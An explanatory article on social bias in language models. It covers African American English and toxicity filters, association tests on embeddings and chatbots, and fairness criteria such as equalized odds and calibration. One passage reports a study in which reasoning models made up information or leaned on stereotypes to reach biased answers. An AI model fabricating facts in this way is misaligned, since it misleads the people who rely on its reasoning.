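# Social bias and unfairness in language models: bias in what a model has learned, unfair results in its tasks, and the case of African American English

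## Language models, dialects and two ways to go wrong

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of human writing to predict which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots use such models, as do many tools that filter online comments, sort documents or answer customers. Writing reflects its writers' attitudes, so a model that learns to predict it also learns associations between groups of people and good or bad qualities. Inherent bias, which many papers call intrinsic bias, is a systematic difference in what a model has learned to associate with social groups or their ways of speaking. It is present before anyone gives the model a task. Task-level unfairness occurs when a system doing a particular job makes worse errors, gives worse service or reaches worse decisions for one group than for another. Much of the research on both concerns African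 American English (AAE), a variety of English spoken by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people.

One example is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scored text for toxicity, by which Jigsaw meant rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a conversation. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gave Perspective's scores for two pairs of phrases, each matching a phrase in AAE with an equivalent in general American English. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, and "Wussup, n*gga!" scored 90%. The pairs came from the linguist Arthur Spears, who had reported that speakers of AAE hear nothing hostile in them.

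Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, that the score expressed the model's confidence that a text was toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. It tracked neither how severe a text was nor how far human raters agreed about it, so a score of 95% did not mean that 95 readers in 100 would object. Users of the service turned scores into decisions by choosing a cut-off, and any cut-off between 7% and 90% would have flagged both AAE phrases and neither of the general American ones.

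The scores also come from a past version of the model. Jigsaw retrained it without numbering its versions, as Hartmann and colleagues complain, so the same words could score differently a year later. When other researchers rescored a collection of texts with a newer version, about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody can run the phrases again. In any case, two pairs would prove little by themselves. The pattern is much weaker in larger samples, but still present. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of how language models come to produce toxic text, found a correlation of 0.16 between a text snippet's Perspective score and the estimated likelihood that the snippet was in AAE.

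### From predicting words to doing a job

Training begins with a guessing game. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text without the word that comes next, and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The program then compares these probabilities with the word that the author actually wrote, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, so that this word would have come out slightly more probable. It repeats the step across an enormous collection of documents. No one has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers. Earlier systems mostly learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, calls the move to this self-supervised learning a paradigm shift, but puts the success of the new models down to their sheer size and to the amount and diversity of their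 training data. (In practice models work with fragments of words as well as whole ones, which changes nothing in the principle.)

After "I saw him", a trained model gives "yesterday" a fair probability and "purple" almost none. Multiplying such probabilities along a sentence gives a probability for the whole sentence:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible string of words, and this probability is much higher for the sort of thing people write than for other strings.

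Training does not separate knowledge of a language from the opinions of the people who write it. If writers use unkind words more often after mentioning one group than another, a model that predicts their text well must give those words a higher probability after mentions of that group. Models learn associations with dialect in the same way. A few words of African American English (AAE) at the start of a post make more AAE likely to follow, so a model must recognize the dialect to predict the post well. It will also learn whatever else tends to appear around AAE in the training text, including other people's remarks about its speakers.

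A program that only continues text is of limited use, so developers adapt it. To make a toxicity classifier, a program that labels or scores text as offensive, they collect posts that annotators (people paid to label examples) have marked as offensive or harmless. They add a small output layer that gives a probability for each label, then continue training the model on these posts. Schneider calls this step fine-tuning, and it needs far less data than the original training. For a chatbot, developers typically train the model on sample conversations and then use preference training, which steers it towards answers that people rate highly. A screening tool may need no further training. An employer can write an instruction, or prompt, that describes a job and asks whether an application fits it, then use the model's continuation as the verdict. Some recent moderation tools work in a similar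 way, with the platform's rules written into the prompt. Because adapting a model costs much less than training one from scratch, different companies often build tools for different purposes on the same model.

### A dialect with its own grammar

A dialect is a variety of a language that a community shares, with its own sounds, words and grammar. Standard American English (SAE), the variety taught in US schools and used in most formal writing, is also a dialect. *Black English for Lawyers* (Walker, 2025), a guide for legal practitioners by a speaker of African American English (AAE), attributes the choice of a standard mostly to historical accident. It describes AAE as following rules that its speakers know without lessons, much as SAE speakers know to say "the big red Canadian ball" and never "the red Canadian big ball". For example, AAE allows "she tall" but not "I tall". Speakers can leave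 out "is" or "are" where SAE could shorten it, so "he a teacher" is grammatical in AAE for "he's a teacher". "I don't know who she" is ungrammatical, just as "I don't know who she's" is in SAE.

Other rules mark distinctions that SAE needs extra words to express. "She drunk" means that she is drunk now, while "she be drunk" means that she is habitually drunk, a form linguists call habitual "be". Walker recalls a lawyer who took a client's "she be drunk" to describe a single occasion. AAE also has negative concord, which spreads a negative across a sentence, so "I didn't see nobody" means that the speaker saw no one. Spanish, Greek and Hebrew do the same, yet the Illinois Supreme Court in 2008 treated the negatives in such phrases as cancelling each other out. "Ain't" has more meanings than many outsiders expect, since it can stand for "isn't" or "haven't" and also for "didn't", as in "I ain't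 know that".

One entry in the guide is directly relevant to the phrase that scored 95%. In AAE, a possessive followed by "ass" can act as a pronoun. Walker translates "ill see they ass monday", from a post about a missed hair appointment, as "I'll see them Monday". The form can be dismissive, depending on the context, but it does not refer to the body. A filter trained on text where the word appears mostly in insults cannot detect this use from the word alone, and Hartmann and colleagues suspect that Perspective relied on such surface features.

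Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) draw on sociolinguistics in *Language (Technology) is Power* to stress that beliefs about a way of speaking, for instance that it is uneducated or offensive, often become beliefs about its speakers. A model can therefore learn a bias against a group from text that never names the group.

Dialect is an imperfect stand-in for race. Twitter accounts do not usually state their owner's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets of known location and census figures on race and ethnicity. Among tweets whose authors had reported their own race, the estimate had a correlation of only 0.21 with being African American, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation must be low partly because the model detects dialect from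 vocabulary. It is also low because many African Americans use AAE only in some settings or never, speakers of both varieties switch between them and may mix them in one sentence, and some people who are not Black use AAE. Evidence that a filter penalises AAE therefore applies to people who write in AAE, and a claim about African Americans as a group needs further evidence, such as results for authors whose race is known. Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets by such authors.

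### Learned associations and unfair results

In a 2019 interview with the University of Washington's Allen School, Maarten Sap clarified that the work on racial bias was about filters that flag harmless tweets when members of a minority write them, not about racist tweets.

Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they used "racial bias" for very different findings. In some papers it meant that a model places names common among African Americans nearer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. In others it meant that toxicity classifiers rate tweets with features of AAE as more offensive. The first finding concerns what a model has learned and may never affect anyone, while the second concerns a tool in use and may lead to someone's post being removed. Some papers justified studying learned associations by citing later decisions, such as screening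 job applications, but did not measure any. Thirty papers gave the unfair distribution of jobs or resources as a motive, and four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Khani and colleagues, 2021) gave an early statement of the distinction for general-purpose models. This long report from Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The report uses "intrinsic biases" for properties of the shared model that affect its applications indirectly but pervasively. For example, a group may appear mainly through stereotypes, hardly appear at all, or so dominate the training text that its outlook becomes the default. Researchers can measure these biases in the model itself, though the harm stays latent until someone adapts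 the model and puts it to use. "Extrinsic harms" are the harms people suffer from a particular application. One of the report's examples is speech recognition that works poorly for speakers of AAE, which would put them at a disadvantage wherever such a system is used to conduct job interviews or transcribe court proceedings.

Schneider adds that a model that has seen too little AAE may serve Black users badly when the task involves text in AAE, but may hurt nobody when the task is to describe plants. Suppose that a moderation tool and a plant-description tool run on the same model, which has learned to associate AAE with rudeness. The moderation tool judges rudeness from wording, so the association affects every verdict, and the tool may well take down "I saw his ass yesterday". The plant tool receives the name of a species and returns a paragraph on its leaves, height and soil. Neither the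 name nor the description involves dialect or manners, so the association has no effect.

A small change to the plant tool would change the conclusion of this thought experiment. If gardeners can type questions in their own words, one of them may ask why her tomatoes "be dying". In AAE, this means that her plants die regularly, which might point to the soil or the site. A tool that treats the phrase as a mistake for "are dying" will look for a recent cause, such as a pest. She then gets worse advice than a neighbour who writes in SAE, even though the tool says nothing rude. Whether a learned bias does harm depends on every step from the user's input to the tool's decision, and inspecting the shared model covers only some of those steps.

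Unfairness can also arise without a shared model. The 2019 version of Perspective was a single-purpose network trained on comments that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity with no information beyond the text. Its scores for the AAE phrases may reflect only those labels, rather than anything a general language model would have learned. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' labels were biased against AAE in the datasets they examined. Bommasani and colleagues' account allows for such cases, because it holds that biased labels and other choices made during adaptation contribute to extrinsic harm alongside intrinsic bias. The source of the unfairness affects who can fix it, since only the maker of a shared model can change how it was trained, whereas whoever built the tool is responsible for faulty labels.

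The distinction between bias in what a model has learned and unfair results in its tasks is less clear for chatbots. Their task is open-ended, and a stereotype the model has learned can reach the user directly in a reply, with no separate decision in between. Bommasani and colleagues count a stereotype produced in this way as an extrinsic harm. Blodgett and colleagues argue that demeaning portrayals of a group are harmful in themselves, whether or not anyone loses a job because of them.

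How much of the unfairness in finished tools comes from the underlying model is an empirical question. Bommasani and colleagues predicted that the share would be large, because the foundation model provides most of a tool's capabilities and adaptation is usually light. They also called for research into how intrinsic biases relate to extrinsic harms. Five years later, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the source and impact of these biases as poorly understood.

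## Bias in what the model has learned

To trace a learned bias to its effects, researchers must be able to measure it, and for that they need a tighter definition. Take two social groups, g and h, and an attribute a, such as pleasantness or a profession. A model links each group to the attribute more or less strongly, and researchers can read the strength of the link from probabilities or from distances between words inside the model. Inherent bias is then

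bias = [link(g, a) − link(h, a)] − r

averaged over many words for each group, many words for the attribute and many phrasings. The averaging makes the difference systematic. A single name may score oddly because it is also a flower or a brand of car, and such accidents tend to cancel out over a long list. The last term, r, is the difference that an unbiased model would show. Papers seldom write it down, though the result depends on it.

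### Difference from what?

Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". In 2016 Google Translate turned "o bir doktor" into "He is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" into "She is a nurse", as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan reported in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). Suppose that the model behind such a tool gives "she" a probability of 30% and "he" 70% when the sentence is about a doctor. Suppose also that its training text calls doctors "she" 25% of the time, and that 40% of doctors are women. With these invented figures, the model's difference between "she" and "he" is 30 − 70 = −40 points, and its bias depends on the yardstick:

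| Yardstick | "She" | "He" | r | Bias of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training text | 25% | 75% | −50 | +10 |
| The facts of the world | 40% | 60% | −20 | −20 |
| Equal treatment | 50% | 50% | 0 | −40 |

The model leans towards women relative to its training text, but towards men relative to the workforce or to equal treatment. Raising "she" to 40% would remove the bias relative to the workforce but triple it relative to the text.

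Comparing a model's bias with the bias in its training text shows whether the learning process exaggerated it. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), which traces learned bias to its sources in the text, cites image-recognition models that showed more gender bias than their training data.

When a model's job is to describe the world, the natural standard is the facts. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of a researcher using historical job advertisements to infer whether men or women did the work. Stereotypical associations would be useful for that task but harmful in a tool that judges job applicants. For many attributes, such as how pleasant a group of people is, no statistics exist to serve as a standard. Accurate shares can also produce lopsided results. If a model gives "she" a 40% probability for doctors, a translation tool that always picks the likelier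 pronoun will call every doctor "he", just as it would at 25%.

Under the equal-treatment standard, r is zero. Most association tests use this standard by design, so a "biased" result means that the model links the two groups to the attribute unequally, regardless of how the groups and the attribute are related in the text or the world.

### The association test

The best-known measure adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment on people. Participants sort words or pictures as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, one key is for White people and good things, and the other is for Black people and bad things. In another round, the pairings are reversed. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) recounts that people are much slower when Black people share a key with good things. Psychologists have taken this delay as a sign of a weaker association.

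Caliskan-Islam and colleagues replaced reaction times with distances in a word embedding. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program computes from the words found near it, so words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. They used a GloVe embedding with 300 numbers for each word, computed from about 840 billion words of web text. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the final version of the study in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

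The test needs four lists: two sets of target words, X and Y (flowers and insects, say), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant). The calculation starts from cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The association of one target word w is its mean similarity to the words in A minus its mean similarity to the words in B:

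s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size d compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

A toy embedding with two numbers per word is enough to see it work. Let the pleasant words be "love" (1, 0) and "peace" (4, 3), and the unpleasant ones "agony" (0, 1) and "awful" (3, 4). If "daisy" is (2, 1), its cosine is 0.89 with "love" and 0.98 with "peace", which gives a mean of 0.94. With "agony" it is 0.45 and with "awful" 0.89, for a mean of 0.67. The association of "daisy" is therefore 0.94 − 0.67 = 0.27. The same steps for three more words give:

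| Word | Vector | Mean cosine, pleasant | Mean cosine, unpleasant | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| daisy | (2, 1) | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| moth | (1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| wasp | (1, 3) | 0.57 | 0.95 | −0.38 |

The flowers average 0.32 and the insects −0.19, a gap of 0.51. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.29, so d = 0.51 / 0.29 = 1.76, close to the maximum of 2. Because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, it measures how cleanly the two sets separate. If every association in the table shrank to a tenth of its size, d would still be 1.76, so small differences between vectors can produce a high score. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the test also reshuffles the target words into random sets and counts how often they produce a larger gap.

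In GloVe, flowers and insects scored 1.50. Names common among European Americans and names common among African Americans scored 1.41 with nearly the same pleasant and unpleasant words, so the embedding separated the two sets of names almost as cleanly as flowers and insects. Male and female names scored 1.81 on words for career and family. Another embedding, trained on Google News, also showed significant effects in every test. The scores are similar in size to those of human participants, but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, because the human scores reflect variation among people and the embedding scores reflect variation among words.

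They also ran a variant that compares the embedding with real-world data. For 50 occupations, they computed how strongly each word was associated with female words and compared the result with the share of women in US labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90, so the embedding had learned very well which occupations have a higher share of women than others. It had not necessarily learned the right shares, since an embedding that exaggerated every imbalance could rank the occupations in the same order.

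### Testing present-day models

GloVe gives a word the same vector wherever the word occurs. Present-day language models compute a new vector for each context, and companies often keep those vectors to themselves. Researchers have therefore turned to what a model predicts or answers. If they can see its probabilities, they can compute a log-probability ratio:

log [P(a | context with g) / P(a | context with h)]

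Suppose a model gives "doctor" a probability of 1% after "She works as a" and 2% after "He works as a". The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is −1, which means the word is half as likely for a woman. Equal probabilities give 0. Testers repeat the comparison over many sentence templates and average the results. Matched guise probing similarly compares dialects, using the same content in AAE and in SAE.

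When a company gives access only to a model's finished answers, testers have to prompt the model to look for bias. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots a shuffled list containing two kinds of words, such as sciences and humanities, and told them to write one of two group words beside each. To score an answer, they in effect add the share of each kind that was paired with its stereotypical group, then subtract 1. A score of 1 means complete agreement with the stereotype, and 0 means balance. Given school subjects and the words "boy" and "girl", GPT-4 put "boy" beside five of seven sciences and "girl" beside five of seven humanities, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. With "white" and "black", it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

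In the spring of 2024, Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four open Llama models. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names. Larger models tended to show more bias than smaller ones. Yet on a standard bias benchmark, GPT-4 had correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by responding that it had too little information.

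The prompt requires the model to pick one of the two words every time, with no option of "neither". A model that leans only slightly towards "white" for each pleasant word, and always picks the likelier option, will still score 1. The model may also continue the pattern once it has written a few such pairs. The score is therefore good evidence of an association's direction but not of its strength. It also agrees only partly with embedding tests. When Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with association scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models, the correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype.

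Another difficulty is that these prompts test a finished chatbot, which its developers have trained to avoid offensive answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the test on 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 without reasoning and 0.18 with it. Only a setting had changed, so what the model had learned was the same in both cases. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and its reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, but reasoning made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

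Apsel and Jones then tried words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but common in unpleasant contexts. Reasoning did not produce a similar reduction for these words. This suggests that the reasoning models corrected for stereotypes they recognized, but not for other learned associations. Reasoning can also worsen bias. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes models that used a stereotype as their main justification or made up information to reach a biased answer.

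Lai objects that tests of a model's answers miss the process behind them. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, therefore counted reasoning tokens, the word fragments a model writes while working towards an answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the paper in July 2026, according to Lai's Diversity Science Lab. In the September 2025 preprint, the model received a rule in each prompt, such as always to put men with career and women with family, or the reverse, and then had to categorise a name such as "Steve". Either rule determines the answer, so a model without the association should need about the same number of reasoning tokens for both.

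OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the common association, and the difference was significant in nine of ten tests. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B mostly showed the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it in the tests on flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, and young and old people, but in the race and gender tests it used more tokens when the rule agreed with the stereotype. It refused 21% of all prompts. About 84% of its refusals came when the rule agreed with the common association, whereas 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against it. None of the five is among the leading models of late 2026.

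Extra tokens are reasonable evidence of a learned association, because a rule that contradicts common usage conflicts with what the model would otherwise predict. They are weaker evidence of anything like human prejudice. Lee and Lai point out that people take the original test under time pressure and the models did not, and that the content of the reasoning did not readily explain the difference in length. The human test is also disputed. *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used …* (Dolan, 2026) describes an analysis of 109,000 sessions which suggests that scores depend more on conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations. If that is right, the label "implicit bias" fits models even less well. The cosine and token-count results would be unaffected, because they were not derived from human reaction times.

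### Stereotypes in free writing

Sorting tasks give a model little chance to write freely. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B write at length. Each model produced 1,000 life-story interviews in the role of an African American man or woman from a named city, as well as thousands of tweets in AAE. Dunlap and McCoy compared this text with 272 recorded interviews with native speakers and a large collection of tweets probably written in AAE.

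The researchers read ten of the invented interviews from each model and often found stories of absent fathers, poverty, gangs and escape through basketball or the army. In some, the speaker also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people. A program that scores emotional tone from −1 to 1 rated the models' writing as more positive than the human speech. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.26, and the people averaged 0.14.

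The models' grammar also differed from that of native speakers. Per 10,000 interview sentences, speakers used negative concord ("I didn't see nobody") about 515 times and GPT-4o-mini used it 23 times. Habitual "be" appeared about 30 times in the human speech, 14 times in Llama's, 11 in GPT-4o-mini's and 5 in Gemma's. Speakers used "ain't" 85 times, while Gemma used it 254 times and GPT-4o-mini less than once.

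The interview prompt, however, specified the speaker's race and city and a natural conversational style, but not AAE. Since many African Americans do not speak AAE in an interview, or at all, a model that answers in SAE is not necessarily wrong. The tweet prompt did specify AAE, and there GPT-4o-mini came much closer to people's use of negative concord, with 205 uses per 10,000 sentences compared with their 250. But it used habitual "be" twice as often as they did.

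Dunlap and McCoy compared the models' grammar with what speakers actually say, but they had no similar baseline for the themes. They did not count how often the real interviews mention hardship or ask the models for the life stories of White speakers. The stereotypes are therefore recognizable, but the study did not measure how much the models overuse them. Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond these three fairly small models. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) reports that the AI security company Giskard found harmful associations in all 23 models it tested, in ten languages.

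### Objections to the measures

Critics object that the results depend on the tester's choice of words. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, note that the embedding test is sensitive both to its word lists and to how often the words occur in the training text. Rare names are a particular problem, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some African American names that appeared too rarely in the text.

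Translated tests show this difficulty too. An earlier Spanish version of the test kept names such as "Amy", which in Spanish suggests a higher social class. Nearly all its nouns for both the sciences and the arts were grammatically feminine, and embeddings place words of the same grammatical gender closer together, so the resulting score might reflect Spanish grammar rather than a stereotype about women. English word lists are also ambiguous. Apsel and Jones point out that "dark" and "light" have bad and good meanings unrelated to skin.

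Lists also reveal only the biases their makers think of. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who never thinks to test for caste, and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. It proposes a program that searches an embedding for biased associations without a prepared list.

The phrasing of a question also affects how much bias a test finds. Bai and colleagues found GPT-4 less biased when they asked about one person at a time than when they made it divide two roles between two people. GPT-4 mostly agreed that a female student should study science, but when it had to place a man and a woman, it tended to put the man in science. The researchers varied their templates and word order to guard against the quirks of any one wording, but this cannot settle whether asking about one person or forcing a choice between two is the fairer test.

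A deeper objection is that an association is not in itself harmful. Every model that has learned English links flowers with pleasantness, and nobody wants to remove that link. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reserve the word "prejudice" for biases with harmful consequences, and argue that no algorithm can identify these without knowledge of the society concerned. To show how harm might follow, they describe a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words. Because the embedding places African American names nearer to unpleasant words, the same review would score lower if the characters had African American names. This program is hypothetical, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between association scores and unfair results in the tasks they tested.

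Blodgett and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they ask anyone who calls a system biased to explain what harm it does, to whom and why. But they count a demeaning portrayal as one such harm. They distinguish allocational harm, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, from representational harm, in which it portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or leaves it out. Such portrayals can also help sustain beliefs used to justify treating people badly elsewhere.

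This reply supports some of the evidence more than the rest, because a portrayal needs an audience. A cosine similarity inside an embedding has no audience until a system turns it into words or decisions, whereas an interview that a chatbot writes for a user does. Such an interview can also demean people without being hostile. A sentiment program will score a cheerful story about escaping the "hood" through basketball as positive, but a reader who grew up in the city in the story may still see a caricature.

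## Unfairness in a particular task

Many language tools do tasks that have correct answers, unlike a chatbot writing a life story. A moderation tool, for example, should flag offensive posts and leave harmless ones alone, so researchers can count its mistakes separately for each group of people. Unfairness in the task shows up as a difference in these mistakes between groups, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call a performance gap. By their account, a hiring tool is unfair if it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

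With more than two groups, a common measure of unfairness is the gap in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups. If a transcription service gets 95% of words right for one group, 93% for another and 80% for a third, the gap is 15 percentage points. Choosing which kind of performance to compare is harder, because a tool can perform equally well for two groups by one measure and very unequally by another.

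### One table, four measures

Suppose a platform runs a toxicity classifier on posts that users have reported, and careful reviewers later decide which of them were offensive. The table, which researchers call a confusion table, sorts 1,000 reported posts by authors in group A and 1,000 by authors in group B. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
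| Offensive but missed (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Harmless and left alone (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

Half of group A's reported posts are offensive, compared with a fifth of group B's. This share, called the base rate, can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to how the authors behave. For example, readers may be quicker to report group B's posts, and so report more harmless ones.

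Four measures follow from the table:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts / all posts | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 920 / 1,000 = 92% |
| False positive rate | harmless posts flagged / all harmless posts | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| Recall | offensive posts flagged / all offensive posts | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| Precision | offensive posts flagged / all flagged posts | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |

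The tool catches four in five offensive posts from either group, and four in five of its flags are right. But it is four times as likely to flag a reported harmless post from someone in group A as one from someone in group B.

Accuracy is the least informative of the four because it combines two kinds of mistake that harm different people. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services, which used more than five million queries. One of the test sets, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written statements about social groups, many of them hateful without using a slur. Perspective and Google's own moderation service had almost the same accuracy on this set, 61.6% and 62.7%, but they made different mistakes. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, while Google's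 service flagged 39.1% of the harmless statements and missed 35.5% of the hateful ones.

### The formal criteria

Let Y = 1 mean that a post is offensive and Y = 0 that it is harmless. Let F = 1 mean that the tool flags it, let S be the score behind that verdict, and let a and b be the two groups. The best-known criteria are then:

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | P(F = 1 given Y = 1, a) = P(F = 1 given Y = 1, b) |
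| Equalized odds | the same, and also P(F = 1 given Y = 0, a) = P(F = 1 given Y = 0, b) |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given F = 1, a) = P(Y = 1 given F = 1, b) |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 given S = s, b), for every score s |

Equality of opportunity requires equal recall across groups, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both criteria. Predictive parity requires equal precision. The tool in the table meets equality of opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalized odds.

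A tool with calibrated scores can still fail predictive parity. For example, a tool might flag every post that scores above 50% and give only two scores in that range, 60% and 90%. In both groups, 60% of the posts scored 60% are offensive, as are 90% of the posts scored 90%, so a score means the same thing whoever wrote the post. If group A has 300 flagged posts at 90% and 100 at 60%, then 330 of its 400 flags are right, a precision of 82.5%. If group B has 100 at 90% and 300 at 60%, only 270 of its 400 flags are right, a precision of 67.5%.

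The names of these fairness criteria can mislead anyone comparing papers, because their use varies. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use "predictive parity" in its standard sense in their main text, but use it to mean equal false positive rates in an appendix. Others loosely equate calibration with equal precision.

Equality of opportunity has a more serious ambiguity, because its meaning depends on which outcome is coded as 1. Hardt and colleagues treat 1 as the advantaged outcome. In their loan example, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and the criterion requires that everyone who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan. The closest parallel in moderation is a harmless post that stays up. If harmless posts were coded as 1, equality of opportunity would mean equal false positive rates, and the tool in the table would fail. Research on hate speech usually codes hateful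 posts as 1 instead, and under that coding the tool passes.

Demographic parity is simpler than any of these. It requires the tool to flag the same share of posts from each group, whatever the posts contain. Hardt and colleagues object that this rules out even a perfect tool when base rates differ, since a perfect tool would flag 500 of group A's posts and 200 of group B's. It also permits careless treatment of one group, since a tool could judge group A's posts well and flag group B's at random, as long as the shares matched.

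### Why they cannot all hold

It would be natural to ask the maker of the tool to keep recall and precision equal and to equalize the false positive rates as well. Arithmetic rules this out. For each group, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relates the three measures to the base rate p:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

The middle term is the number of false positives for each true positive. The other two terms convert this into a share of the harmless posts. The right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. Precision and recall are the same for both groups, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the base rates. If the base rates differ, a tool that catches at least one harmful post can have equal precision, recall and false positive rates across the groups only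 if it never flags a harmless post.

Making the false positive rates in the table equal would also change other results. If the tool wrongly flagged 160 of group B's harmless posts instead of 40, both groups would have a false positive rate of 20%, but group B's precision would fall to 50% and nobody in group A would be better off. If the tool instead cut group A's false positives from 100 to 25 and changed nothing else, both rates would be 5% and group A's precision would rise to 94%. This also breaks predictive parity, but it is plainly an improvement. Readers cannot tell from a gap alone whether closing it would help anyone, so each group's rates need to be reported too.

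Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They use a stricter form of calibration, in which, for example, 60% of the posts in each group that score 60% must be offensive. They add two balance conditions: the average score of offensive posts must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of harmless posts. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

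The reason takes only a few lines. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If offensive posts average x and harmless ones y, then

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, or equivalently (1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x)

Group A's base rate of one half requires y to equal 1 − x, and group B's base rate of one fifth requires y to equal a quarter of 1 − x. Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, so every offensive post must score 100% and every harmless post 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

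Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants and found support for both sides. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in these data reoffended, a score with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal error rates. The proof does not establish which criterion is better, which Chouldechova treats as a social and ethical question that depends on what happens to people with a high score.

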